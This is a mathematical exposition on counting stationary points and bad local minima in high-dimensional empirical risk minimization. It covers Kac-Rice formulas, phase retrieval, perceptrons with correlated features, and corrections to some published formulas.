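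### Reducing the formula to a few numbers

An optimization over all probability laws $\nu$ looks intractable, but almost every term is linear in $\nu$. The exceptions are the relative entropy and the terms that depend on $A$ and $r$. If we fix $A$ and $r$ and impose the constraints with Lagrange multipliers, what remains has the form $\int F\,d\nu-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu\|\mu_q)$ for a function $F$, and the best law has density proportional to $e^{F/\alpha}$ relative to $\mu_q$. With $\delta=m/\alpha$, this gives

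$$\frac{d\nu}{d\mu_q}\;\propto\;|1+\ell''\delta|\;\exp\Big\{-\frac{\ell'^2}{2\alpha A}-\operatorname{Re}(\delta)\,h\ell'-a\,\ell-b\,(s-qh)\,\ell'\Big\},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the multipliers for the risk and for the gradient towards $\theta^*$. The unknowns are now a few numbers. The factor $|1+\ell''\delta|$ has a counterpart for convex losses, where the inverse of the proximal map, $u=h+g\,\ell'(h)$, has derivative $1+g\,\ell''(h)$.

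The optimal law $\nu$ predicts the joint distribution of fitted and true projections at the stationary points that dominate the count, and hence their Hessian spectrum. Maillard and colleagues derived scalar formulas of this kind for each of the counts below, with the rigour usual in theoretical physics. For low-index points and for their bound on minima, they never found more than one solution numerically. For all stationary points together, they found two competing solutions in a small range of parameters, and which of them dominates changes abruptly.

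### Restricting the count to minima

Gradient descent that settles down usually does so at a local minimum, so the total number of stationary points is less important than the number with index zero. That number is hard to compute because $\kappa$ and the bulk contain no information about single eigenvalues, and one negative outlier is enough to turn a minimum into a saddle. Maillard and colleagues therefore work with larger sets of points that contain all the minima:

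$$\mathcal C_{\text{min}}\;\le\;\mathcal C_{\text{signal}}\;\le\;\mathcal C_{\text{low}}\;\le\;\mathcal C_{\text{all}} .$$

The low-index count $\mathcal C_{\text{low}}$ includes stationary points whose index is a vanishing fraction of $d$. For this count, the supremum in the formula is restricted to laws $\nu$ for which the lower edge of $\rho_\nu$ is at least $r$, so that the bulk of the Hessian is non-negative. A Hessian with a non-negative bulk almost certainly has a low index, while one with a partly negative bulk has a low index only if the whole bulk moves, which has negligible probability. The formula is therefore exact for this count, but it only bounds the number of minima from above.

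The count $\mathcal C_{\text{signal}}$ also requires the curvature towards the hidden direction to be non-negative:

$$\int\Big[\ell''\,\frac{(s-qh)^2}{1-q^2}-h\,\ell'\Big]d\nu\;\ge\;0 .$$

This curvature depends only on the projections, so the condition is linear in $\nu$ and adds one more multiplier. Every minimum satisfies the condition, but so do some saddles, because the Hessian can still have a negative eigenvalue whose eigenvector combines $\theta^*$ with other directions.

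In the example $\frac12\theta^\top S\theta$, the low-index stationary points are the eigenvectors near the lower edge of the bulk, and only the two unit vectors along the bottom eigenvector are minima. All four complexities are zero, because the number of minima, 2, and the number of stationary points, $2d$, do not grow exponentially in $d$.

The extra condition changes the result in phase retrieval. Maillard and colleagues find that $\mathcal C_{\text{low}}$ stays positive for some overlap and risk at every finite $\alpha$, while $\mathcal C_{\text{signal}}$ becomes negative everywhere once $\alpha$ is large enough. A likely reason is that the population risk is flat on the equator $q=0$. With finitely many samples, noise creates many minima of the risk restricted to the equator. On the full sphere these points are saddles from which the risk decreases towards $\theta^*$, and they remain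 as more samples weaken the noise.

### Eigenvalues close to zero

The calculation replaced the logarithm of the determinant by an integral over the limiting spectrum. This step needs care because the logarithm is unbounded at zero. A single eigenvalue of size $e^{-d}$ lowers $\frac1d\log|\det|$ by 1 but does not affect the limiting spectrum.

Maillard, Ben Arous and Biroli needed to show that the eigenvalues smaller than $d^{-c}$, with $c$ between 0 and 1, contribute nothing in the limit. The probability of an exception has to be smaller than $e^{-d^{1+\eta}}$ for some $\eta>0$, so that exceptions cannot affect an exponentially large expectation. The bound is plausible because neighbouring eigenvalues repel each other, which makes a cluster near zero unlikely. They did not prove it, and relied on work then in progress by Ben Arous, Paul Bourgade and Benjamin McKenna.

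Small eigenvalues are not a problem if we want only an upper bound. Replacing every eigenvalue smaller than a constant $\tau$ by $\tau$ can only increase the determinant, and the logarithm is then bounded below. Asgari and colleagues use this cutoff to prove an upper bound without any assumption about small eigenvalues, letting $n$ and $d$ go to infinity first and then $\tau$ to zero.

### A larger process that is Gaussian

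A second technical obstacle is that the Kac-Rice formula requires control of the gradient's density near zero, and the gradient of an empirical risk is a non-linear function of the data. Maillard, Ben Arous and Biroli obtained this control under a condition on the distribution of the slopes. Asgari and colleagues avoid the non-Gaussian gradient by treating the projections as additional unknowns.

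For one parameter vector, one hidden direction and no regularizer, they introduce vectors $v$ and $v_0$ of length $n$ and consider

$$\zeta(\theta,v,v_0)=\Big(X^\top\ell'(v,v_0),\;\; X\theta-v,\;\; X\theta^*-v_0\Big).$$

For fixed $\theta$, $v$ and $v_0$, every entry of $\zeta$ is linear in the data matrix $X$, so $\zeta$ is Gaussian. It vanishes exactly when $v$ and $v_0$ are the true projections and the gradient of the risk is zero, so its zeros match the stationary points one to one. Eliminating the blocks for $v$ and $v_0$ shows that the Jacobian determinant of $\zeta$ equals, up to sign, the determinant of $X^\top DX$, and this matrix is $n$ times the Hessian.

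The new process has more coordinates than independent sources of randomness. The inner product of its first block with $\theta$ is $(X\theta)\cdot\ell'$, and the inner product of its second block with $\ell'$ is $(X\theta-v)\cdot\ell'$. Their difference is $v\cdot\ell'$, which does not depend on $X$. Both blocks vanish at a zero of $\zeta$, so $v\cdot\ell'=0$ there, and the same argument gives $v_0\cdot\ell'=0$. These two deterministic equations define a surface in the space of $(\theta,v,v_0)$. Asgari and colleagues apply the Kac-Rice formula on this surface and then bound the resulting integral by an integral over a thin shell around the surface.

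Their theorem bounds the expected number of local minima with given statistics, for any fixed number of parameter vectors and hidden directions. The statistics are the law $\nu$ of the projections and the law $\mu$ of the coordinates of the parameters, scaled by $\sqrt d$. With one parameter vector, uncorrelated features and no regularizer, the rate per dimension is

$$\frac{\log\alpha}{2}+\frac{\|\theta\|^2}{2}-\frac12\log\int\ell'^2d\nu+\kappa(\nu)-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu\|\mathcal N(0,R))-\mathrm{KL}(\mu\|\mathcal N(0,1)),$$

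where $R$ contains the inner products of $\theta$ and $\theta^*$, and the last relative entropy is conditional on the coordinates of $\theta^*$. The bound is the supremum of this expression over laws that satisfy the stationarity equations and give a non-negative bulk. If both vectors have length 1, the smallest value of the last term at overlap $q$ is $-\frac12\log(1-q^2)$, and the expression becomes the formula for the sphere, apart from the shift $r$. The factor for the share of the sphere is thus also a relative entropy, for coordinates of the parameter.

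The loss need not be convex, but the other conditions on the loss and the features are the same as in the convex result. The theorem leaves out parameter vectors longer than a fixed length, near-singular points of the surface and points with almost no slope, so minima that fit the data almost exactly need a separate argument. Without a regularizer, the method also needs $\alpha>1$, because with fewer samples than dimensions every minimizer lies in an affine space of minimizers of dimension at least $d-n$, so there are infinitely many. The method needs Gaussian features because otherwise the gradient has no explicit density at zero.

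### From an expected count to the location of minima

If the rate is negative for some set of statistics, Markov's inequality implies that minima with those statistics exist only with exponentially small probability. This is most useful when the rate is zero at a single pair of laws $(\mu_*,\nu_*)$ and negative everywhere else, which Asgari and colleagues call rate trivialization. Every local minimum that the theorem covers then has statistics close to $(\mu_*,\nu_*)$, so we know its training error, its distance from the true parameter and its Hessian spectrum.

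For convex losses, Asgari and colleagues prove that the rate is never positive and is zero only where $\nu$ is the law of the proximal map's output, and they use this to obtain the formulas for multinomial regression. In *Topological trivialization in non-convex empirical risk minimization*, Montanari and Saeed (2026) reduce the supremum to one over finitely many parameters for non-convex losses with one parameter vector. They also prove a sufficient condition for rate trivialization. If the population risk has a unique minimizer, the condition typically holds once $\alpha$ exceeds a constant, whereas earlier general results needed at least a constant times $\log d$ samples per dimension.

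Rate trivialization is weaker than uniqueness. A risk could still have many minima with nearly the same statistics, as long as their number does not grow exponentially. Montanari and Saeed expect the minimizer to be unique in these cases but do not prove it.

### Why the expected number can mislead

The annealed complexity can be positive even when a typical landscape has no minima. Suppose some property $w$ of the whole data set is close to 0 in typical data and close to any other value $t$ with probability about $e^{-dt^2/2}$. Suppose also that the loss has $e^{d(2w-1)}$ minima when $w>\frac12$ and none otherwise. Typical data sets then have no minima, and in 100 dimensions the chance of even one is about $e^{-12.5}$, or four in a million. But the expected number of minima is about $e^{d}$. Most of this expectation comes from data sets with $w$ near 2, which have probability about $e^{-2d}$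 but $e^{3d}$ minima each.

Bounding the second moment is a simple way to go beyond the expectation, because the probability that $N\ge1$ is at least $\mathbb E[N]^2/\mathbb E[N^2]$. Computing $\mathbb E[N^2]$ requires counting pairs of stationary points. Eliran Subag did this in 2017 for a class of spherical spin glasses, which are among the few models where the expected and typical numbers grow at the same rate.

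Wang, Díaz and Jiang (2026), in *Benign population landscapes do not transfer to empirical risk minimization*, encounter the same gap for phase retrieval with the loss $|(x\cdot\theta)^2-(x\cdot\theta^*)^2|$. When the dimension $d\ge4$ is fixed and $n$ grows, the expected number of spurious minima grows at least like $n^{d/2-1}$, or $n^4$ when $d=10$. They note that rare data sets with very many minima could account for this growth, so they prove separately that spurious minima exist with a limiting probability above 0.136, whatever the dimension. These minima persist because the loss has kinks, and near a saddle of the population risk a small random kink can outweigh the smooth negative curvature.

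For typical landscapes, physicists use the quenched complexity, the limit of $\frac1d\mathbb E[\log N]$, which by Jensen's inequality is at most the annealed complexity. Maillard, Ben Arous and Biroli computed it with the replica method. For a whole number $p$, the moment $\mathbb E[N^p]$ is a Kac-Rice integral over $p$ points, involving the joint density of their gradients and the product of their Hessian determinants. The determinants factorize because the bulk of each Hessian is almost non-random. The points therefore affect each other only through their overlaps and their projections of the same samples. Maillard, Ben Arous and Biroli then assumed that all pairs of points have the same overlap and extrapolated $p$ to zero. The result is a variational formula like the annealed one, with the overlap as an additional variable. The extrapolation is not rigorous, and the equal-overlap assumption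 can fail.

In early 2026, the rigorous results still concerned the expected number of stationary points. The 2019 theorem gives the exact growth rate for all stationary points on the sphere, provided the estimate for small eigenvalues holds. For local minima, Asgari and colleagues proved only the upper bound, which they expect to be tight when the Hessian at a stationary point has no negative outliers. Proving this would not determine the typical number, because the matching lower bound would still be for the expected number. Maillard and colleagues also use expected numbers and suggest a quenched calculation may explain part of the remaining disagreement between their predictions and simulations of gradient descent.

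## How do correlated features change the number of stationary points?

In many models they do not change it at all. Suppose the covariance $\Sigma$ is invertible and the risk has no penalty and no constraint on $\theta$. Since $x_i=\Sigma^{1/2}g_i$, the prediction $x_i\cdot\theta$ equals $g_i\cdot\theta'$ with $\theta'=\Sigma^{1/2}\theta$. The risk at $\theta$ is then the risk $\hat R_0$ of a model with the independent features $g_i$, evaluated at $\theta'$. Differentiating gives

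$$\nabla\hat R(\theta)=\Sigma^{1/2}\,\nabla\hat R_0(\theta'),\qquad \nabla^2\hat R(\theta)=\Sigma^{1/2}\,\nabla^2\hat R_0(\theta')\,\Sigma^{1/2}.$$

The two gradients vanish at corresponding points, so the stationary points match one to one for every data set. By Sylvester's law of inertia, the two Hessians also have the same number of negative eigenvalues at these points, so minima match minima and saddles match saddles. If the labels depend on a hidden direction $\theta^*$, the hidden direction in the problem with independent features is $\Sigma^{1/2}\theta^*$, and the covariance affects the expected count only through the variance of $x\cdot\theta^*$. Asgari and colleagues use this change of variable to extend their bound on the number of minima to correlated features, and the results of Montanari and Saeed for non-convex losses extend in the same way.

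Correlated features do change the speed of descent, because they multiply each Hessian eigenvalue by a factor between the smallest and largest eigenvalues of $\Sigma$. Least squares has one stationary point either way, but at four samples per dimension, gradient descent takes 11 steps to shrink the slowest-decaying error tenfold when the features are independent, and 64 in the earlier example with variances 1 and 10. In the coordinates $\theta'$, the update is $\theta'\leftarrow\theta'-\eta\,\Sigma\nabla\hat R_0(\theta')$. The factor $\Sigma$ changes the path, so gradient descent can end in a different minimum from the same starting point.

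The correspondence no longer holds when the loss includes a penalty. The ridge penalty $\frac\lambda2\|\theta\|^2$ becomes $\frac\lambda2\theta'^\top\Sigma^{-1}\theta'$, which penalizes directions of high variance less. For example, the loss $\frac14((x\theta)^2-1)^2$ for a single sample with one feature $x$ has three stationary points for any $x\neq0$. With a ridge penalty and $\lambda=2$, there is one if $x^2=1$ and there are three if $x^2=10$. A constraint on the norm has a similar effect, because the change of variables turns the unit sphere into an ellipsoid.

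### A perceptron on the unit sphere

Tsironis and Moustakas count stationary points under such a constraint. Their basic model is a perceptron, a single unit that applies a function to one projection of the data. It has no labels:

$$\hat R(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(x_i\cdot\theta),\qquad \|\theta\|=1 .$$

They assume more samples than dimensions and a covariance with bounded eigenvalues, a limiting spectrum and at most finitely many outliers.

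The covariance enters through two numbers,

$$\rho=\theta^\top\Sigma\,\theta,\qquad q=\theta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\theta .$$

In this section $q$ does not denote an overlap. The variance of the projection $h=x\cdot\theta$ is $\rho$, so with unlimited data the risk depends on $\theta$ only through $\rho$. For independent features, $\rho=1$ everywhere on the sphere, so the population risk is flat and all the structure in the landscape comes from sampling noise. Correlations give the population risk a slope, so the landscape depends on both that slope and the noise. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, $\rho q\ge1$, with equality only if $\theta$ is an eigenvector of $\Sigma$.

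Most points on the sphere have nearly the same $\rho$ and $q$, namely the averages $\langle t\rangle$ and $\langle 1/t\rangle$ over the eigenvalues $t$ of $\Sigma$. The share of the sphere with other values is about $e^{-dI(\rho,q)}$, where

$$I(\rho,q)=\sup_{b,c}\;\frac12\Big\langle\log\Big(1+b\,(t-\rho)+c\,\big(\tfrac1t-q\big)\Big)\Big\rangle .$$

To see why, let $M=I+b(\Sigma-\rho I)+c(\Sigma^{-1}-qI)$. Every point with the required $\rho$ and $q$ satisfies $\theta^\top M\theta=1$, so a Gaussian with precision matrix proportional to $M$ has the same density at all of them. Since the Gaussian has total mass 1, the volume of these points is at most a multiple of $(\det M)^{-1/2}$, and the best choice of $b$ and $c$ makes this bound tight.

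If half the variances are 1 and half are 10, the share $p$ of the squared length of $\theta$ in the high-variance directions determines both $\rho$ and $q$. Then $\rho=1+9p$, $q=1-0.9p$ and $I=-\frac14\log(4p(1-p))$. A typical point has $p=\frac12$. In 100 dimensions, a random point has $p$ near 0.9 with probability about $e^{-26}$.

### The gradient and the Hessian

As before, we condition on the projections $h_i$ and write $\nu$ for their empirical law. Let $A$ be the average of $\ell'^2$ under $\nu$ and $r$ the average of $h\ell'$. The component of $x_i$ orthogonal to $\theta$ is the sum of a term proportional to $h_i$ and an independent remainder. The gradient along the sphere is therefore Gaussian, with mean $\frac r\rho(\Sigma\theta-\rho\,\theta)$. Its covariance is $A/n$ times the remainder's covariance, and the remainder's covariance equals $\Sigma$ up to low-rank terms.

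Those low-rank terms do not affect the determinant of the covariance to leading order, but we need its inverse exactly. The inverse covariance of the remainder is the block of $\Sigma^{-1}$ orthogonal to $\theta$, and

$$(\Sigma\theta-\rho\theta)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\Sigma\theta-\rho\theta)=\rho^2q-\rho .$$

Correlations thus change the exponent of the gradient's density at zero, per dimension, by

$$-\frac12\langle\log t\rangle-\frac{\alpha r^2}{2A}\Big(q-\frac1\rho\Big).$$

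The last term lowers the density wherever the risk has a radial slope $r$ and $\theta$ is not an eigenvector of $\Sigma$.

Given a zero gradient, the Hessian is a weighted sample covariance matrix with covariance $\Sigma$ and weights $D=\ell''(h)$, minus $r$ times the identity, up to low rank. The coupled equations for $a$ and $\delta$ give its bulk. They are also the stationarity conditions of its log-determinant, which is an extremum over the same two scalars:

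$$\kappa=\operatorname*{extr}_{a,\delta}\;\operatorname{Re}\Big\{\alpha\int\log(1+D\delta)\,d\nu+\big\langle\log(at-r)\big\rangle-\alpha\,a\,\delta\Big\}.$$

### The assembled formula

The projections are independent draws from a Gaussian with variance $\rho$, so an atypical law $\nu$ costs $\alpha$ times its relative entropy. For stationary points with risk $e$, the annealed complexity is

$$\mathcal C(e)=\sup_{\rho,q,\nu}\Big[\frac{1+\log\alpha}2-I-\frac{\langle\log t\rangle}2-\frac{\log A}2-\frac{\alpha r^2}{2A}\Big(q-\frac1\rho\Big)+\kappa-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\nu\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,\rho)\big)\Big],$$

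over laws with $\int\ell\,d\nu=e$. When $\Sigma=I$, $\rho=q=1$, the three terms that involve $I$, $\log t$ and $q-1/\rho$ vanish, and $\kappa$ reduces to the logarithmic integral for independent features. What remains is the theorem of Maillard, Ben Arous and Biroli. Lagrange multipliers again replace the supremum over $\nu$ by one over a few numbers, about ten in total.

The linear loss $\ell(h)=h$, whose two stationary points lie along the average sample $\bar x$, provides a test in which correlations matter. As for independent features, $A=1$ and $\kappa=\log|r|$. After we maximize over $\nu$ and $r$, the formula becomes

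$$\sup_{\rho,q}\Big[-I(\rho,q)-\frac12\log q\Big]-\frac12\langle\log t\rangle .$$

When half the feature directions have variance 1 and half have variance 10, the maximum is at $p=10/11$, where the complexity is zero. This $p$ is correct because $\bar x$ has ten times as much variance in the high-variance directions. Points with this $p$ are rare on the sphere, which lowers the complexity by 0.277 per dimension, but the gradient has a higher density at zero there, which raises it by the same amount.

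Tsironis and Moustakas analytically test the quadratic loss $\frac12h^2$, whose stationary points are the sample eigenvectors. The complexity is zero inside the bulk and negative outside, as it is for independent features. For the same two variances and $\alpha=4$, the formula gives a complexity of zero to five decimal places at eigenvalue 1, with $p=0.0179$. The deterministic equivalent gives the same $p$ for the sample eigenvectors at that eigenvalue. At eigenvalue 3, in the gap between the two parts of the bulk, the complexity is $-0.24$.

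### How many stationary points there are

Tsironis and Moustakas evaluate only the quadratic loss. They don't compute the complexity numerically for any specific covariance, leaving that to later work because the optimization is probably non-convex. With many samples per dimension, however, the formula simplifies enough to solve by hand.

For independent features and large $\alpha$, the law $\nu$ stays close to a standard Gaussian. Stein's identity, $\mathbb E[\ell''(h)]=\mathbb E[h\,\ell'(h)]$, then makes the average curvature weight equal to the shift $r$, so the two cancel. The bulk of the Hessian is a narrow semicircle around zero with variance $\mathbb E[\ell''^2]/\alpha$. The powers of $\alpha$ in the determinant and in the gradient's density also cancel, which leaves

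$$\mathcal C\;\to\;\frac12\log\frac{\mathbb E[\ell''^2]}{\mathbb E[\ell'^2]}$$

if this is positive, and zero otherwise. More data shrink the noise without reducing the number of stationary points, because there is no population slope for the noise to compete with.

Now suppose the variances take a few distinct values, and the population risk rises or falls steadily with $\rho$. Its slope drives the stationary points towards the eigenspaces of $\Sigma$. Within one eigenspace $\rho$ is constant, so the population risk is flat again and noise creates stationary points there, but in fewer dimensions. If a share $w$ of the directions has variance $t$, the complexity near that eigenspace tends to

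$$\frac w2\,\log\frac{t\;\mathbb E[\ell''^2]}{\mathbb E[\ell'^2]},$$

with $h$ of variance $t$. Expanding the full formula for two equal groups gives the same expression. For the loss $\ell(h)=\cos h$ the population risk is $e^{-\rho/2}$ and the logarithm is $\log(t\coth t)$. The table compares covariances with average variance 1.

| Variances, in equal shares | Complexity for large $\alpha$ |
|---|---|
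| 1 | 0.136 |
| 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.126 |
| 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75 | 0.078 |
| 0.1, 0.3, ..., 1.9 | 0.034 |

The group with the largest variance dominates each count. Spreading the variances further makes every group smaller, and for a continuous spectrum the complexity should tend to zero as $\alpha$ grows. So under a norm constraint, correlations can remove most of the stationary points that noise alone would create. This takes more samples when the variances are closer together, because the slope between neighbouring groups must exceed the noise.

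These figures include saddles of every index. Tsironis and Moustakas expect minima to dominate at low risk, and saddles with many descent directions at high risk. They suggest that gradient descent slows down at the risk where the bulk of the Hessian becomes non-negative. The formula ties that risk to a value of $\rho$, which determines the test error. This would predict test error from the landscape alone if gradient descent stops at the stationary points that dominate the expected count, but they did not test this.

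### Outliers of the covariance

A finite number of outlier eigenvalues does not change any average over the spectrum, so the bulk of the Hessian and the term $\langle\log t\rangle$ also stay the same. However, outliers widen the range of $\rho$ and $q$, because $\theta$ can point along an outlier direction.

Suppose $\Sigma=I+s\,uu^\top$, and let $w=(\theta\cdot u)^2$. Then $\rho=1+sw$, which can be anywhere from 1 to $1+s$. Without the outlier eigenvalue $1+s$, $\rho$ could only be 1. The rate function $I$ is finite in this range only if we require the argument of its logarithm to stay positive at the outlier as well as in the bulk. The supremum is then $-\frac12\log(1-w)$, which is the correct rate for a squared overlap $w$ with a fixed direction.

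Setting $w=0$ recovers the formula for independent features, so outliers can never lower the annealed complexity of all stationary points. They can raise it if points with $w>0$ are more numerous. This argument does not apply to minima, because a stationary point orthogonal to $u$ has curvature $(1+s)\int\ell''d\nu-r$ along $u$. Where this is negative, the point is a saddle, even if it would be a minimum for $s=0$.

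### A hidden direction in the labels

Tsironis and Moustakas extend the count to the case where a teacher, a model of the same form with hidden parameter $\theta^*$, generates the labels $\sigma(x\cdot\theta^*)$. The loss is the squared difference between $\sigma(h)$ and $\sigma(s)$, where $s=x\cdot\theta^*$. The count now also depends on the overlap $o=\theta\cdot\theta^*$ and the covariance $\theta^\top\Sigma\theta^*$ of $h$ and $s$, which are equal when the features are independent.

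The published formulas for this case contain several errors, which we can find by repeating the derivation or setting $\Sigma=I$. The normalization of the law of projections, which also appears in the basic model, is wrong too.

| Published expression | Problem | What shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization of the law of projections | Factor $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$ missing | Quadratic loss at $\alpha=4$ would have complexity 3.68, not 0 |
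| Curvature weight $(\sigma(h)-\sigma(s))\,\sigma''(h)$ | Term $\sigma'(h)^2$ missing | The Hessian would vanish at a perfect fit |
| Gradient term with a teacher | $-\frac12\log A$ missing | The count would depend on the units of the loss |
| Cost of the overlaps with the teacher | Two signs reversed | With $\Sigma=I$, any non-zero overlap would have infinite cost |
| Density of the gradient with a teacher | Signs reversed and a constraint missing | The density could grow as the mean gradient moves away from zero |

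The missing constraint arises because the two projections of a sample determine its component along $\theta^*$. The gradient has no noise in that direction, and its component there must vanish exactly:

$$\int(s-o\,h)\,\ell'\,d\nu=0 .$$

Maillard, Ben Arous and Biroli use the same condition for independent features. Under this condition, the correct exponent has the same form as for the basic model, but with $1/\rho$ replaced by $v^\top K^{-1}v$, where $K$ is the $2\times2$ covariance of $(h,s)$ and $v=(1,o)$. When $\Sigma=I$, $v^\top K^{-1}v$ equals 1 and the term vanishes, as it should.

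### Two competing data sets

The third model has two data sets with different covariances $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$, and the perceptron should output a value near 0 on one and near 1 on the other. Its motivation is adversarial training, where a discriminator learns to reject data that resemble its target. The risk is a difference of two averages:

$$\hat R(\theta)=\frac1{n_1}\sum_{i=1}^{n_1}\ell_1(x_i^{(1)}\cdot\theta)-\frac1{n_2}\sum_{i=1}^{n_2}\ell_2(x_i^{(2)}\cdot\theta).$$

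A perceptron uses only one projection of the data, so Tsironis and Moustakas do not expect it to discriminate well. They study it to see how competition shapes the loss landscape. With unlimited data, the risk depends on $\theta$ only through $\theta^\top\Sigma_1\theta$ and $\theta^\top\Sigma_2\theta$, so each stationary point is an eigenvector of a combination $c_1\Sigma_1-c_2\Sigma_2$ whose coefficients depend on the point itself.

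The Hessian is a difference of two weighted matrices minus a multiple of the identity. Removing one sample from each data set in turn gives the deterministic equivalent of the difference,

$$G\approx(a_1\Sigma_1-a_2\Sigma_2-zI)^{-1},$$

with

$$a_1=\mathbb E\Big[\frac{D_1}{1+D_1\delta_1}\Big],\qquad a_2=\mathbb E\Big[\frac{D_2}{1-D_2\delta_2}\Big],\qquad \delta_j=\frac1{n_j}\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_jG),$$

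where $D_j$ is now the second derivative of $\ell_j$. So there are two pairs of scalars instead of one. If $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$ do not share eigenvectors, their separate spectra no longer suffice, because the trace depends on the angles between the two sets of eigenvectors. The geometric cost involves five quadratic forms in $\theta$.

The gradient density also needs a correction here. Tsironis and Moustakas replace the noise covariance, a sum of two conditional covariances, with the same combination of $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$. This is exact for a single data set, but with two different covariances it drops a rank-one matrix. The mean gradient generally has a component along that matrix, so the omission changes the exponent at leading order. Linear losses again provide a test, because the risk then has exactly two stationary points and the complexity should be zero. With equal sample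 sizes, $\Sigma_1=I$ and the variances of $\Sigma_2$ split between 1 and 10, the published expression gives a complexity of at least 0.008. Restoring the rank-one matrix gives zero.

### The unproved step and related results

The derivation uses the same unproved assumption about a random matrix's determinant and near-zero eigenvalues as the 2019 count for independent features. Tsironis and Moustakas expect it to hold for their models and point out that the log-determinant of such matrices has Gaussian fluctuations with finite variance. This result describes typical data sets, whereas the assumption concerns extremely rare ones. They note that existing proofs do not cover their matrices.

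The rigorous theorems cover correlated features only where the change of variable applies. Montanari and Saeed, like Asgari and colleagues, allow a general $\Sigma$ without a penalty but require $\Sigma=I$ with one. Correlated features would change the phase retrieval counts of Maillard and colleagues, who assume independent features and restrict $\theta$ to the unit sphere. If $\theta$ could have any length, the correlations would affect the counts only through the variance of $x\cdot\theta^*$.

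## When do bad local minima disappear?

A local minimum is bad, or spurious, if its loss is higher than the global minimum. Gradient descent that settles there never finds the best parameter. Some bad minima exist only because the sample is finite, and enough data removes them. Older guarantees of this needed the number of samples per dimension, $\alpha$, to grow with the dimension. Mei, Bai and Montanari's 2016 theorem requires a constant times $\log d$, which doubles between a thousand dimensions and a million. For phase retrieval, Jian-Feng Cai and colleagues showed in 2021 that the bad minima of the normalised loss disappear once $\alpha$ exceeds a constant that doesn't depend on $d$. The counting formula gives an estimate of that constant and describes the minima that exist when $\alpha$ is below it.

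### Phase retrieval in eight numbers

Maillard and colleagues carry out the count for the normalised loss $(h^2-s^2)^2/(a+s^2)$, mostly with $a=0.01$. Here $h=x\cdot\theta$ and $s=x\cdot\theta^*$ are the projections of a sample, and $q=\theta\cdot\theta^*$ is the overlap. Dividing by $a+s^2$ makes the loss close to a relative error.

The awkward part of the count is the requirement that the bulk of the Hessian be non-negative, because it seems to involve the whole spectrum. Write $D=\ell''$ for the curvature weight, $r$ for the average of $h\,\ell'$ and $\delta$ for the Stieltjes transform of the Hessian at zero, divided by $\alpha$. The bulk is non-negative if some $\delta>0$ satisfies

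$$1+D\delta>0,\qquad \mathbb E_\nu\left[\frac{D}{1+D\delta}\right]-\frac1{\alpha\delta}=r,\qquad \mathbb E_\nu\left[\left(\frac{D\delta}{1+D\delta}\right)^2\right]\le\frac1\alpha .$$

The equation is the usual one for the bulk, evaluated at zero. It can have a second positive solution that is not the Stieltjes transform, and the inequality excludes it. For a fixed $\delta$, the equation and the inequality are linear in the law $\nu$ of the projections, so Lagrange multipliers can enforce them. With $w=(s-qh)/\sqrt{1-q^2}$ for a sample's component towards the signal, the law that dominates the count is

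$$\frac{d\nu}{d\mu_q}\propto(1+D\delta)\exp\Big\{-\frac{\ell'^2}{2\alpha A}-\delta h\ell'-c_1\ell-c_2\,w\ell'+c_3\Big[\frac{D}{1+D\delta}-h\ell'\Big]+c_4\big[Dw^2-h\ell'\big]\Big\}.$$

The multipliers $c_1$ and $c_2$ fix the loss and the gradient in the direction of the signal, as in the count of all stationary points. The multiplier $c_3$ keeps the bulk non-negative, and $c_4\ge0$ enforces non-negative curvature along $\theta^*$.

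The numerical problem has eight unknowns: six multipliers, $\delta$, and the mean squared slope $A$. Two of the multipliers have known values at the optimum, so they do not appear above as unknowns. For given $\delta$ and $A$, finding the multipliers is a convex problem, and a second optimizer then adjusts $\delta$ and $A$. Solving the whole problem takes about a minute on a laptop.

At overlap zero, the predicted minima occupy a band of loss values. The band narrows as $\alpha$ grows and disappears at $\alpha\approx7.49$, where the bound on the count turns negative. When Maillard and colleagues allowed any loss value, the count was always largest at overlap zero, so for $\alpha$ above 7.49 the calculation predicts no bad minima at any overlap. The condition on the curvature along $\theta^*$ only begins to matter near $\alpha=7.0$, because below that the most numerous low-index points already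 satisfy it.

At the most numerous of the predicted minima, the bulk of the Hessian touches zero at every $\alpha$ in the calculations, so these minima are only marginally stable. Their predictions $h$ also lie close to $\pm s$ on the training samples, so the model fits the labels closely even though $\theta$ is orthogonal to $\theta^*$, the direction that produced them.

Minima with unusually low loss, however, do contain information about the signal. For $a=1$ and $\alpha=3$, Maillard and colleagues looked at minima with half the typical loss and found a positive count only in a range of overlaps away from zero.

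### When a counted minimum is a saddle

Some counted points are still saddles, because the loss can curve downwards along a mixture of $\theta^*$ and other directions. For example, the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0.3\\0.3&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

has positive curvature along both axes, yet one of its eigenvalues is $-0.06$.

In the Hessian of the risk, all the other directions together have this effect. Eliminating them from the eigenvalue equation leaves an effective curvature towards the signal,

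$$\mathbb E_\nu[Dw^2]-r\;-\;\delta\,\mathbb E_\nu\left[\frac{D^2w^2}{1+D\delta}\right].$$

The count requires $\mathbb E_\nu[Dw^2]-r\ge0$. A true minimum needs the whole expression, including the subtracted term, to be non-negative. Since that term is always positive, the count includes some points whose Hessian has a negative eigenvalue.

Maillard and colleagues detect these points by combining the count with the theory of outliers. They solve the counting problem at a chosen loss and overlap, which gives the law $\nu$ of the projections. They then insert this law into the outlier equation

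$$z=\mathbb E_\nu\left[\frac{Dw^2}{1+D\,\delta(z)}\right],$$

where $z$ is an eigenvalue of the Hessian before the shift by $-r$ and $\delta(z)$ comes from the equation for the bulk. The right-hand side falls as $z$ rises towards the bulk from below. An eigenvalue therefore lies below the bulk exactly when, at the lower edge, the right-hand side is smaller than the edge itself. At this BBP transition the eigenvector begins to overlap with the signal. Because the bulk of the most numerous minima starts at zero, any eigenvalue below it is negative, and the supposed minimum is a saddle.

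As $\alpha$ grows, this instability spreads from the minima with the highest loss to those with the lowest.

| Samples per dimension ($a=0.01$, overlap 0) | Prediction |
|---|---|
| below 2.76 | Stable minima at every loss in the band |
| 2.76 to 4.39 | Minima with high loss are unstable, those with low loss still stable |
| 4.39 to 7.49 | The count is positive, but the predicted points are unstable at every loss |
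| above 7.49 | The count is negative, so no bad minima remain |

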